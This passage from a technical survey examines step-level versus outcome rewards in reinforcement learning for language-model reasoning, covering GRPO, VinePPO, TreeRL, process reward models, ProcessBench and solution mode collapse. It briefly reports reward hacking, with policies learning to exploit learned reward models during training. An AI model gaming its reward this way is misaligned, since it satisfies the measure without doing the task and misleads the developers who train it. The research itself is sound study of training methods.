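These experiments support DeepSeek's view that step rewards are hard to design, but they don't show that outcome rewards are enough. On the price problems, ordinary GRPO failed too. All three models ended with an accuracy of exactly 50% because they answered "Unknown" to everything, which is right only on the unanswerable problems. GRPO can't correct such a policy because the five rollouts for each problem are either all right or all wrong, so their advantages are zero.

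The successful remedy, called ANCHOR, was to add a correct worked solution to each group of rollouts, so that at least one response always earned a reward. With it, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 99.3% on the price problems. The added solution is a form of step supervision, since it shows the model one complete path. This does no harm in the price problems, because only one chain of equations leads to the answer. On the handshake problem, a developer would have to choose between adding S and H.

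### Matched comparisons from 2026

Several experiments from 2026 compared outcome rewards with step-aware rewards under otherwise similar conditions, and most favour at least some step supervision. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K using GRPO with five rollouts per problem, and changed only the reward between runs. The process reward was the share of a solution's steps that matched a calculation in the dataset's solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the dataset's. The last column of the table comes from a closer look at 45 test problems.

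| Weight on process / outcome | Accuracy (%) | Logically valid solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 63.73 | 22 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 61.10 | 60 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 57.40 | not reported |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 49.30 | not reported |
| 0 / 1 | 53.75 | 40 |

Process rewards alone beat outcome rewards alone by 10 points. The abstract says they also led to more valid reasoning, but the last column shows the opposite. The model trained only on process rewards wrote fewer valid solutions than the one trained only on answers. Its solutions were also longer, and GPT-4o often found contradictions in them. Its steps matched the reference less often (64% against 77%), even though training had rewarded matching it, so it is unclear why this model was more accurate. Partial credit may help a weak model learn when it seldom reaches the right answer. The process reward also depends partly on the answer, since the last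 calculation in a GSM8K solution usually produces it.

This reward would be a poor choice for problems with several solutions. Suppose the reference is H, whose calculations give 90 and 45. If S shows each addition separately, at most one of its nine steps matches, so it scores at most 0.11 before the length penalty. W matches on one of its two steps and scores 0.5. Training would then favour the wrong path over a correct one, which can't happen with an outcome reward.

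*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied the same balance on logical reasoning tasks, with a nearly fixed training budget. With outcome rewards alone, reinforcement learning lowered performance on abductive tasks, which ask for an explanation of observations. Rewarding a match with the expected reasoning, at a weight of 0.2, was enough to fix this. But Palandye and colleagues found that a small process weight did harm, so the best mixture seems to depend on the task and the model.

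*GRPO-VPS* (2026) reports that supervising intermediate steps improved results with one method but not with another. For one model, GRPO with outcome rewards averaged 41.0% over four tests. The paper's own method, which adds step supervision, averaged 43.6% with responses about 11% shorter. S-GRPO, an earlier method of the same general type, averaged 39.1%.

The computation needed for scoring complicates these comparisons. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its step-aware method with eight rollouts per problem generally matched or beat DAPO with 16. DAPO is a relative of GRPO that rewards only outcomes. But the process reward model has to read every step, which can substantially increase the computation used in training, so the paper claims an advantage for a given number of rollouts, not for a given amount of computation.

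### What an answer check misses

A reward given only at the end penalizes correct steps along with mistakes, as whole-solution pairs do. In a sample of W, the correct count of ordered pairs gets the same −1.73 as the mistake. On hard problems, the model may never earn a reward. Agrawal and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned no reward on 82.9% of the problems in DAPO-Math, a harder collection than MATH, before training and on 78.2% after one pass through the data. When no sample in a group earns a reward, only the KL penalty remains, and it pulls the policy back towards the reference policy.

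Critics also object that an answer check rewards flawed reasoning when the result happens to be right. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) observes that GRPO can hardly distinguish the quality of responses with the same correctness label. That is an advantage for S and H, since neither deserves to rank above the other, but it is a fault when one of the paths is flawed. Path E counts 100 ordered pairs and halves them to get 50. If the policy then subtracted 5 for no valid reason, it would reach the correct answer of 45 and get the same +0.58 as S. With twelve people, the same method gives 67 handshakes instead of 66.

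How much this matters depends on how often a wrong method produces a right answer. Lightman and colleagues call such false positives the main weakness of supervision by final answers, but say the MATH dataset arguably overemphasizes them. Uesato and colleagues found false positives more often in models trained on final answers than in models trained to imitate worked solutions. A wrong method is less likely to pass by chance when the final answer is longer or when a program is checked against more tests.

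The case for leaving reasoning paths unranked covers only problems with checkable answers, and many tasks don't have them. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, rules and language models can both verify short answers against a known solution, but this doesn't extend well to open-ended writing, where correctness is a matter of judgment. For such tasks, DeepSeek went back to preference pairs. It had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of responses four times, kept the pairs with a clear average difference, and trained a reward model on 66,000 of them. It used this reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

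### Step credit from branching rollouts

A middle course keeps the answer check as the only source of reward but works out which steps contributed to it. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) restarts the language model from points within a solution by feeding it the prefix again, then measures the policy's chance of reaching a correct answer from there.

Their method is a version of PPO, which normally trains a second network, called a value network, to predict the final reward from each prefix. VinePPO replaces those predictions with measurements:

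1. The policy writes a solution, and the program divides it into steps.
2. The current policy completes each prefix $K$ times, and the share of correct completions is the estimated step value $\hat V$.
3. The advantage of a step, as in GPO, is the change in value that it brings. With $s_t$ for the prefix before step $t$, this is
$$\hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$
For the last step, the actual reward takes the place of $\hat V(s_{t+1})$.
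4. PPO updates the policy, giving every token in a step that step's advantage. The extra completions serve only to estimate values, and the policy does not train on them.

In the two-fork model, counting ordered pairs gets an advantage of −0.2 and stopping gets −0.5, the same as in GPO. Starting the sum gets +0.3, finishing it gets 0, and halving gets +0.5. Most of the penalty for W falls on stopping, which is the actual mistake, whereas GRPO spreads the penalty evenly over both steps.

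On average, this doesn't change the direction of training. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that their gradient estimate is unbiased for any $K$, so over many samples it averages to the gradient of the plain outcome reward. In the two-fork model, both methods on average raise S, raise H by less, and lower W. The benefit is less noise in each update, which matters most when a group is small. The table shows the update from a group with one S, one W and no H, assuming exact value estimates, with each row on its own scale.

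| Method | S | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.60 | −0.15 | −0.65 |
| VinePPO | +0.16 | +0.02 | −0.23 |

GRPO makes the same update as the preference pair S over W and lowers H, whereas VinePPO raises H only slightly. VinePPO still gives counting ordered pairs a negative advantage, but it re-estimates values with the current policy, so this penalty fades as the policy learns to halve.

The estimates are noisy. With the paper's default of nine completions per prefix ($K = 9$), noise alone would make the count of ordered pairs look like an improvement about one time in eight. Raising $K$ from 1 to 3 and then to 9 made the trained model more accurate.

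Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on MATH and GSM8K, using 64 training solutions per problem for every method. VinePPO was more accurate than PPO and GRPO in all four cases. Its extra completions made each update take up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and twice as long for the large one. It still reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time PPO took for the small model and two thirds for the large one. These timings compare VinePPO with PPO, which uses extra compute for a value network that GRPO doesn't have.

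The VinePPO paper also examined why PPO did worse. It took the average score of 256 completions per prefix as the true value, then tested how often each method picked the best of five possible next steps. PPO's value network did little better than chance for most of the training, while VinePPO's estimates were consistently accurate. This may explain why GRPO could drop the value network without losing accuracy.

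Other methods train on the branches instead of discarding them. *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has the policy write several solutions, then branch from the tokens where it was least certain. A step's value is the share of branches through it that reach a correct answer. Its reward is its improvement over the previous step plus its improvement over the average for the whole problem. Finishing the sum in S gets 0 in VinePPO but would get +0.3 here, because it lies on a path that does better than average. TreeRL then reduces the reward of shared steps, which would otherwise count once for every branch.

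Branching yields more solutions for the same amount of generated text, because branches share their openings. Hou and colleagues got 30 responses per problem from roughly the amount of generated text needed for 16 separate ones. Averaged over five mathematics tests and one programming test, TreeRL scored 44.5% with a 14-billion-parameter model, and ordinary sampling with outcome rewards scored 41.6%. With a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the lead was 1.3 points. TreeRL also trained on almost twice as many responses per update, so the additional training computation may explain some of its lead.

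*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies branching to agents that act over many turns, and picks the branching points at random. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for choosing branching points inefficiently and for generating text in two separate rounds.

Branching can't detect a flawed step that leads to the right answer, because it infers all credit from the answer check. If path E has reached 50 and most completions from there fail, subtracting 5 for no valid reason raises the chance of success from near 0 to 1. VinePPO would give that step more credit than any step in S or H.

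## How far step labels can be trusted

Step values can also mislead in the opposite direction, by giving a low score to a sound step when the policy has trouble completing the solution from there. VinePPO can tolerate this because it re-estimates the values as the policy changes. The error does more harm when a developer stores the values as correctness labels and trains a reward model on them.

### Labels from rollouts

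Suppose a model finishes S's opening correctly in 7 of 8 tries and H's opening in 2 of 8. The soft labels are 0.875 and 0.25, so a method that favours the higher value trains the policy towards S, although both openings are valid. The gap only measures how often this model fails to halve 90. *SCAN* (2025) explains that a reward model trained on such labels estimates the completing model's potential to reach the answer, not whether the step is correct.

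Hard labels would mark both openings as correct here, since at least one completion succeeded from each. They fail when success is rare. If the true success rate from a valid step is 10%, all eight completions fail 43% of the time ($0.9^8$), and the step counts as wrong. Running more completions reduces this error but increases the opposite one, because a wrong step from which the model recovers 10% of the time produces the same results:

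| Completions per step | Valid step marked wrong | Wrong step marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 57% |
| 16 | 19% | 81% |
| 32 | 3% | 97% |

Soft labels have a large sampling error too. At 95% confidence, 2 successes in 8 are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 65%, and 7 in 8 with a rate from 47% to almost 100%. These ranges overlap, so eight completions per opening are too few to tell which one this model handles better. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) proposes training on the count, 2 successes in 8 trials, instead of treating 0.25 as the true value. That guards against overfitting to noise, but the reward model still learns to predict the policy's chance of success.

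### The first-error convention

Correctness labels don't depend on the policy in this way, but they need a rule for the steps that follow a mistake. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a step that finds x = 2 when the right value is 3. The algebra after it may be valid and still produce wrong values, so annotators could reasonably label those steps correct or incorrect. Halving the wrong count of 100 in path E is one such step.

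The usual solution is to label only the first error. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) treat a prefix as wrong if it contains an error, which makes every longer prefix wrong too. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for science and logic problems, also requires identifying only the earliest error.

This convention treats S and H equally, but it ignores everything after the first mistake, including a correction. If a model counts 100 ordered pairs, notices the slip, changes the count to 90 and halves it, the label still marks the first step as the mistake. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 often check and revise their work like this, but Jia and colleagues' main analysis covers only reasoning without self-correction. Another benchmark, PRMBench, requires finding all the wrong steps as well as the first, according to *GPRM* (2026).

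Even experts often disagree about which step in a solution contains the first error. ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and the Olympiad-level collections OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled each solution until three agreed, and the researchers discarded it if no three of five did. This removed about 30% of the labelled solutions, so ProcessBench scores describe the less disputed cases. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three annotators had all agreed on only 48%.

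The ProcessBench annotators also hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Lightman and colleagues had withheld worked solutions to avoid favouring one path. The ProcessBench annotators were told to verify each step of the given solution, but the reference solutions may still have put unusual methods at a disadvantage.

### What the Qwen team found

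Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team compared sources of step labels by training a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each. The table gives F1 scores on ProcessBench. F1 is the harmonic mean of how often the model finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a flawless one, so a model that accepts everything scores 0. The last column shows average accuracy on seven other tests when the reward model picks one of eight solutions.

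| Source of labels | Solutions | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language-model judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Rollout labels did best on grade-school problems and worst on Olympiad problems, as expected if the labels depend on the policy's ability. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on Qwen's rollouts accepted only 41% of flawless solutions. The model trained on the judge's labels for the same solutions accepted 97%, so the labels must explain the difference. By contrast, the model trained on Math-Shepherd's rollouts accepted 94% of flawless OlympiadBench solutions but located the first error in only 7% of flawed ones.

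The last column almost reverses the ranking. No reward model beat a majority vote, which reached 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that best-of-8 selection checks only the final answer, so it doesn't penalize a reward model for tolerating flawed steps that lead to a correct answer. Solutions with flawed steps and correct answers are common on hard problems. In ProcessBench, experts found an error in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with correct answers, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

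As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which rollouts and the judge agreed on the location of the first error. This left about 40% of the data, and training on it worked about as well as training on all of the judge's labels. The filter removes many false labels, but it can also remove unusual valid paths. If rollouts from H's opening fail but the judge accepts the opening, the filter removes H, and the reward model gets no training signal about whether H is right or wrong.

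The reward models from this work remain hard to beat. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall ProcessBench result, though the paper's own method beat it on MATH. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version scored about 82 on GSM8K, 77 on MATH and 66 to 67 on the two Olympiad-level sets.

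General-purpose models are also worse at locating the first error than at classifying individual steps. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested several on 100 artificial logic problems with 7 to 10 steps. The best, Gemini 3.1, classified 94.1% of steps correctly but found the first unsupported step in only 82.5% of cases. To locate the first error, a model has to judge that step and every step before it correctly.

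### Overcrediting plausible steps

An average F1 score can hide a strong bias toward accepting or rejecting steps. On PRMBench, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter reward model accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of incorrect ones. Agrawal and colleagues call this overcredit bias and trace it partly to the training data. In PRM800K, most steps are correct even though most solutions fail, so a model that scores each step separately learns to favor the "correct" label. GenPRM, which writes out an analysis before judging, does not show this bias. It accepted only 52% of correct steps and rejected 74% of incorrect ones.

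PRISM replaces separate step labels with comparisons, as Tree-PLV does. It applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the scores of a correct and an incorrect next step after the same prefix. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs, and using later steps from the same solution as incorrect next steps brought the total to about 220,000. Training starts with pairs that the model already separates well and moves on to harder ones.

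On PRMBench, PRISM reduced the share of incorrect steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but the share of correct steps rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. PRMBench may be a favourable test because it was built from PRM800K. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes models trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison for that reason.

The drawback is clearer in the ProcessBench results. PRISM found more first errors on all four datasets but accepted fewer flawless solutions (73% instead of 83% on Omni-MATH, and 73% instead of 86% on OlympiadBench). Average F1 fell slightly, from about 73 to 72. Some column labels in the paper's table appear to be swapped, so these figures follow its description of the trade-off.

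Agrawal and colleagues argue that this is a good trade because accepting wrong work does more damage than rejecting right work. Let $p$ be the share of a policy's solutions that are right, $a$ the share of wrong solutions that a checker accepts, and $b$ the share of right ones that it rejects. If the checker picks at random among the solutions it accepts, accuracy with many samples approaches

$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a}$$

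If $a$ is 0, the limit equals 1 for any $b$ below 1, so rejecting correct solutions only increases the number of samples needed. If half of the solutions are correct and the PRMBench rates for steps also hold for whole solutions, the limit is 58% for the original model and 65% for PRISM.

The argument is weaker when the checker accepts some wrong solutions. With $a$ at PRISM's 47%, a checker that rejected half of the right solutions would have a limit of only 52%. The formula also doesn't distinguish between kinds of right solutions. A checker that accepted every S and rejected every H and W would reach 100% accuracy, but nobody would ever see H. In reinforcement learning, the same checker would train the policy to stop producing H.

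PRISM's extra pairs create this risk for one kind of valid path. Agrawal and colleagues label a later step as incorrect when it comes too early, though they acknowledge that it may be correct in itself. A solver who knows the formula might answer the handshake problem immediately with 10 × 9 / 2 = 45. Training on these pairs would lower that step's score because it skips the count of 90. PRISM still scored about 99% on PRMBench's test of several correct solutions to one problem, close to the original model's 99.7%. But a checker that accepts most steps will do well on such a test, so the result is weak evidence of how PRISM treats unusual solutions to hard problems.

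Used as the reward in GRPO training, PRISM raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's GSM8K accuracy to 42.5%, compared with 31.2% with the original reward model. MATH-500 accuracy rose only from 14.2% to 15.8%, and scores on two harder test sets fell slightly.

### Rewards conditioned on earlier steps

Other repairs change how a reward model learns from the labels, or do without step labels altogether. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, propose conditional reward modelling, which builds the first-error convention into the reward. The model predicts $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ is the first to put the solution beyond recovery, given that no earlier step did. The probability that the solution is still on course after step $t$, and the reward for that step, are

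$$C_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} (1-h_k), \qquad r_t = \log(1-h_t)$$

The rewards add up to the log of the final $C_t$, so each reward is one step's contribution to the predicted outcome. If the model assigns an $h$ of 0.05 to the step in W that counts ordered pairs and 0.70 to the decision to stop, the rewards are −0.05 and −1.20. No reward can exceed zero, so a policy can't raise its total by adding steps. In the experiments, policies trained with two other process reward models became long-winded and repetitive as their accuracy fell, but the policy trained with conditional rewards did not.

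This design gives H some protection, because when a solution ends in a right answer, training pushes every $h_t$ in it towards zero, whatever rollouts would have shown. But the error positions in failed solutions come from Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. If a model reaches the right answer from H's opening in 2 of 8 tries on average, all eight completions fail about 10% of the time, and the reward model then learns from a copy of W that the sound count was the mistake. The method depends heavily on these positions. Without them, best-of-128 accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 56.6% to 38.2%.

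A 7-billion-parameter model reached 77.8% on MATH-500 with conditional rewards and no answer check, compared with 76.2% with the answer check alone and 71.6% with an ordinary process reward model. The lead over the answer check was larger on the 2024 AIME (43.3% against 30.0%), but that is a difference of four problems.

### Step scores learned from outcomes

Jia and colleagues remove rollouts entirely. They assume that a solution is right only if every step is right, and train a model to predict the final outcome from its most suspicious steps. Let $p_t$ be the predicted probability that the prefix up to step $t$ contains an error. The predicted probability that the whole solution is wrong is a weighted average:

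$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much of the weight goes to the worst prefix. If the two prefixes of W have error probabilities of 0.05 and 0.70, the second gets 66% of the weight at $\tau = 1$ and 96% at $\tau = 0.2$. Taking only the maximum would fit the assumption exactly, but in trials the model then learned to score the last prefix and gave trivial scores to the rest.

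A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on Math-Shepherd's solutions averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench. The same model trained on the rollout labels for those solutions averaged 27.8, so discarding the step labels improved the score. That higher score is still well below the 56.5 that the Qwen team got from human labels.

This method counts every step of a successful H solution as correct, even if most attempts at H fail. Jia and colleagues prove that their loss can recover the true step labels, but the proof assumes a limit on how much more often a correct prefix appears in failed solutions than in successful ones. If the policy never finishes H, the count of 90 appears only in failed solutions, and nothing in the data distinguishes it from a mistake. The answer check also accepts flawed solutions that reach the right answer, so the method counts their flawed steps as correct.

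### Labels from a model's own probabilities

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* trains a reward model without step labels or known answers. It inserts a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and measures the probability that a language model assigns to each sign. The score for a first error at step $j$ is the log-probability of a plus after every earlier step and a minus after step $j$. The language model scores several solutions together, using earlier ones as examples for later ones. The reward model then learns to predict the first-error positions with the highest joint scores.

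The resulting model averaged 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 when the same 14-billion-parameter language model judged each solution alone. This is close to the Qwen team's result with a much larger judge, though the training data differ. This method does not penalize H for being hard to finish. But the probabilities reflect plausibility under the scoring model, so a valid but unfamiliar argument may get a low score and a familiar-looking mistake a high one.

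These scores worked better than human labels as a training reward. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model trained with them reached 82.9% on MATH-500, compared with 80.1% when trained with the answer check. When the researchers trained the reward model on PRM800K's human labels instead, the policy learned to exploit it within 50 iterations. When the policy was a general-purpose Qwen model, it eventually exploited both reward models.

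### Deductions that a solver can check

In formal logic, a program can decide whether a step is valid. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, have a model write each step of a logic puzzle both in English and as a formal statement. A solver, which determines whether a set of constraints can all hold at once, then applies three tests:

- **Valid:** the statement is consistent with the puzzle's rules and clues, and its negation is not.
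- **Novel:** the statement is valid, doesn't repeat a clue, and doesn't follow from the rules and the earlier steps alone.
- **Contradictory:** the statement can't hold together with the rules, the clues and the earlier accepted steps.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cy each own a different pet: a cat, a dog or a fish. Ann owns the fish, and Ben doesn't own the cat. One solver might first deduce that Ben owns the dog and then that Cy owns the cat, while another might deduce these in the opposite order. All four steps are valid and novel, so both paths get equal credit, regardless of how rarely a policy writes either one.

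The order of steps can still affect whether a step counts as novel. "Ben doesn't own the fish" is novel as a first step but redundant once the solution has established that Ben owns the dog. A larger weakness is that the model itself translates the clues into formal statements. The solver checks that the translated clues have a unique answer, but mistranslated clues can also have one, and the solver will then accept deductions from the wrong puzzle.

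On ZebraLogic, a set of such puzzles, the method beat the best outcome-only training by up to 15.4 points. Labels of this quality don't carry over easily to ordinary mathematics. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, training on 20,000 artificial logic examples raised a model's average ProcessBench score from 4.1 to only 19.2.

### Matching one reference solution

A cheaper source of step labels is a stored solution to the same problem. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, use this approach for problems with images. Each step of a response must state a result, and a program checks whether that result matches one in the reference, in the same order. With $F$, $A$ and $K$ equal to 1 if the format is valid, the answer is right and the last step agrees with the answer, and $M$ the share of steps that match, the reward is

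$$R = 0.10\,F + 0.25\,A + 0.75\,A\,M\,(1 + 0.15\,K)$$

A response with a wrong answer gets no credit for matching steps, so W can't outrank a correct path as it could under Palandye and colleagues' reward. Correct paths can still get very different rewards. If the reference is H, a copy of H gets 1.21, while S written in nine steps matches only the final 45 and gets 0.45. W gets 0.10. In a GRPO group of these three, S falls below the average reward of 0.59, so its advantage is negative (−0.30) and training makes it less likely. If the reference were S instead, H would lose credit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a valid alternative derivation may receive incomplete credit, and they describe the match as a training signal, not proof of correctness.

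The same bias can enter a reward model through its training data. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to corrupt correct steps and another to detect the corruption. A program decides whether a changed step is wrong by comparing its wording, names, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. If the first model replaced H's opening with the start of S's sum, the numbers and operations would differ, so the program could label a valid step as an error, which would teach the detector to reject it. Juneja and colleagues report that their method raised final-answer accuracy by 3.4 points over the strongest earlier reward model, but this doesn't measure how often the detector rejects valid alternatives.

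### The labels each approach needs

The five approaches to training need different labels, and some of these are much easier to get than others.

| Approach | Label it needs | Where such labels exist |
|---|---|---|
| Compare single steps | A real error and a sound replacement after the same prefix | Human labels for competition mathematics; language-model judges elsewhere |
| Rank sets of solutions | Which solutions are equally good | Any problem with an answer check, if right answers count as equal |
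| Use graded scores | Quality scores that are comparable across methods of solution | Language-model judges, whose errors can exceed the gap between two correct solutions |
| Score each step by itself | Correctness up to the first error, whatever the method | Human labels for competition mathematics; solvers for formal puzzles |
| Reward the verified answer | Whether the answer is right | Problems with a known answer or a reliable test |

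The table does not list rollouts as a source of correctness labels, though they suit methods such as VinePPO that need only the current policy's chance of success. A developer who needs to know whether a step is valid has to rely on people, a judge or a solver. Usually no solver is available for an unusual path through an Olympiad problem, and even experts with a reference solution often disagree about where the first error is.

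## Whether several correct paths survive training

These approaches also differ in whether a policy that can solve a problem in several ways can still do so after training, which accurate labels alone would not settle. A solution mode is a class of correct responses that count as the same solution, whatever their wording. Mode collapse occurs when a policy's correct responses become concentrated on fewer modes. In the handshake problem, S, which adds 9 + 8 + ... + 1, and H, which halves 90, are two modes. If S makes up 57% of a policy's correct solutions before training and 99% afterwards, the policy has collapsed, even if its accuracy has risen to 100%.

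Most research on the subject concerns reinforcement learning with an answer check (RLVR). Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *The Choice of Divergence* that this training often raises accuracy on a single attempt but lowers pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. Researchers disagree about the cause.

### An objective that copies the reference policy

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what policy perfect training would produce. They start from a formula that defenders of preference pairs also use: when S and H earn equal rewards, the best policy keeps them in the reference policy's ratio, whatever the strength $\beta$ of the KL penalty. The defenders consider this harmless, but GX-Chen and colleagues consider it a fault because a correct but rare solution can never become more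 likely relative to a common one.

Unequal rewards are riskier. At $\beta = 0.001$, a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by $e^{0.1/0.001} = e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. If a judge scores S slightly below H, training would therefore nearly eliminate S. Juneja and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse from their proof that it leaves every action with a nonzero probability, but that guarantee means little in practice when the probability can be as small as $10^{-43}$.

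GX-Chen and colleagues tested their theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for either number in the right format. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Usually it was 1, which the base model already favoured.

The theory explains only part of this result, and the training process must explain the rest. With equal rewards, the best policy keeps the base model's ratio, so it cannot favor 2. Any run that settled on 2 moved away from the optimum, and a run that started with a mixture and ended with only 1 went past it.

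### A feedback loop in training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) describe such a process in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. A policy that writes S more often than H is rewarded for S more often. Each reward makes S more likely, so the next batch of samples contains more of it.

To isolate this effect, they give each outcome its own adjustable number and follow the average update, without sampling noise. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the policy's average reward, then

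$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Suppose S and H both earn 1, W earns 0, and the policy's accuracy is $P$. Then $a_S$ and $a_H$ both equal $1-P$, and the right-hand side becomes $(p_S - p_H)(1-P)$. This is positive whenever $p_S > p_H$, so S's lead keeps growing.

Sinha and colleagues call the growth exponential and the collapse inevitable. With equal rewards it is much slower than that, because the factor $1-P$ shrinks as accuracy rises. If S, H and W start at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, their equation gives these values:

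| Accuracy | Ratio of S to H | Share of correct solutions that are S |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (start) | 1.3 | 57% |
| 95% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 99% | 2.6 | 72% |
| 99.9% | 5.6 | 85% |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the policy reaches each accuracy sooner, but with large groups this doesn't change the ratios in the table. Chance also matters in real runs. A run may settle on 2 because a few early batches had more 2s than 1s.

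A small grid world illustrates the loop. Two endpoints earned the same reward, but 35 routes led to one and only 7 to the other. Under GRPO, the policy reached both early in training, but by the end nearly every sample went to the first, even with a bonus for randomness. A KL penalty resists this drift by pulling the ratio back towards the reference policy's. The two theories are therefore compatible, because the objective determines where the policy should end up, and the feedback loop can carry it further when the penalty is weak.

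### A model that cannot represent the ideal

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, adds a third cause. With rewards of 0 and 1, every policy that is always right gets the maximum reward, whether it writes one solution or a hundred. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the KL penalty selects one of these policies, the reference policy with its wrong answers removed. For the two-fork policy, the filtered version would write S 57% of the time and H 43%.

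The model can lose correct paths during training if it can't represent the filtered policy. A small $\beta$ then favours the most accurate policy the model can represent, and a model can memorize one correct response more easily than it can reproduce the right proportions of many.

Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three digits from 0 to 2, which are valid if the first digit equals the last. Nine of the 27 sequences are valid. The policy picks each digit based only on the previous one, so it has no access to the first digit when it picks the third. At $\beta = 0.2$, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the policy can produce by copying the previous digit. At $\beta = 0.1$, it put 97% on 000 alone. The six valid sequences other than 000, 111 and 222 kept at most about 3% in either case, while the filtered policy would give them about 49%.

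In this example, preserving variety meant producing many invalid sequences. Among policies with the same short memory, the one that best covered the filtered distribution produced valid sequences only 39% of the time. A large language model conditions on its whole prefix, so its limits are less severe, but Dymetman cites proofs that for some simple checks, no standard language model can match the filtered policy.

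He also tried a policy that could see both earlier digits, so it could represent the ideal. It still collapsed at small $\beta$ when training started from the base model, but much less when training started from a policy trained with a stronger penalty. This supports the view that the course of training matters as well as its objective.

All three accounts start from the fact that an answer check gives S and H equal rewards, so the reward does not favor keeping both. They also agree that weakening the KL penalty does not help the rarer solution. They differ on how far a policy should drift from the reference ratio when rewards are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues expect no drift, Sinha and colleagues expect the policy to drift until only one outcome remains, and Dymetman expects it to drift as far as the model's limits push it.

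### ModeBench

To measure collapse, one has to decide when two correct responses are different solutions. Comparing words counts a paraphrase as a new solution, and asking a language model to judge adds the judge's errors. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid both problems with ModeBench, a benchmark from Princeton University in which a program checks each response and also identifies its solution mode. It has five domains:

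| Domain | Task | What distinguishes two modes | Average known modes per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Colour a network so that connected points differ | The colours | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | The calculation | 4.5 |
| Python | Write a function that returns a factor of each of four numbers | The factors returned | 229 |
| MathIR | Solve an equation with moves from a menu | The intermediate equations | 5 |
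| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients that meet dietary limits | The set of ingredients | 18 |

Only Countdown and MathIR count different routes to the same answer, like S and H, as separate modes. In the MathIR problem $x/2 + (-9) = -1$, for example, a solver can subtract −9 from both sides and then multiply by 2, or multiply by 2 first and then subtract −18. Both routes end at $x = 16$. In the other three domains, a new mode is a different answer. The prompts also ask for the solution without any working, so ModeBench does not measure variety in free-form reasoning.

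Its diversity measure is the probability that two correct responses to the same problem belong to different modes. If $q_c$ is the share of correct responses in mode $c$, this equals

$$\mathrm{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

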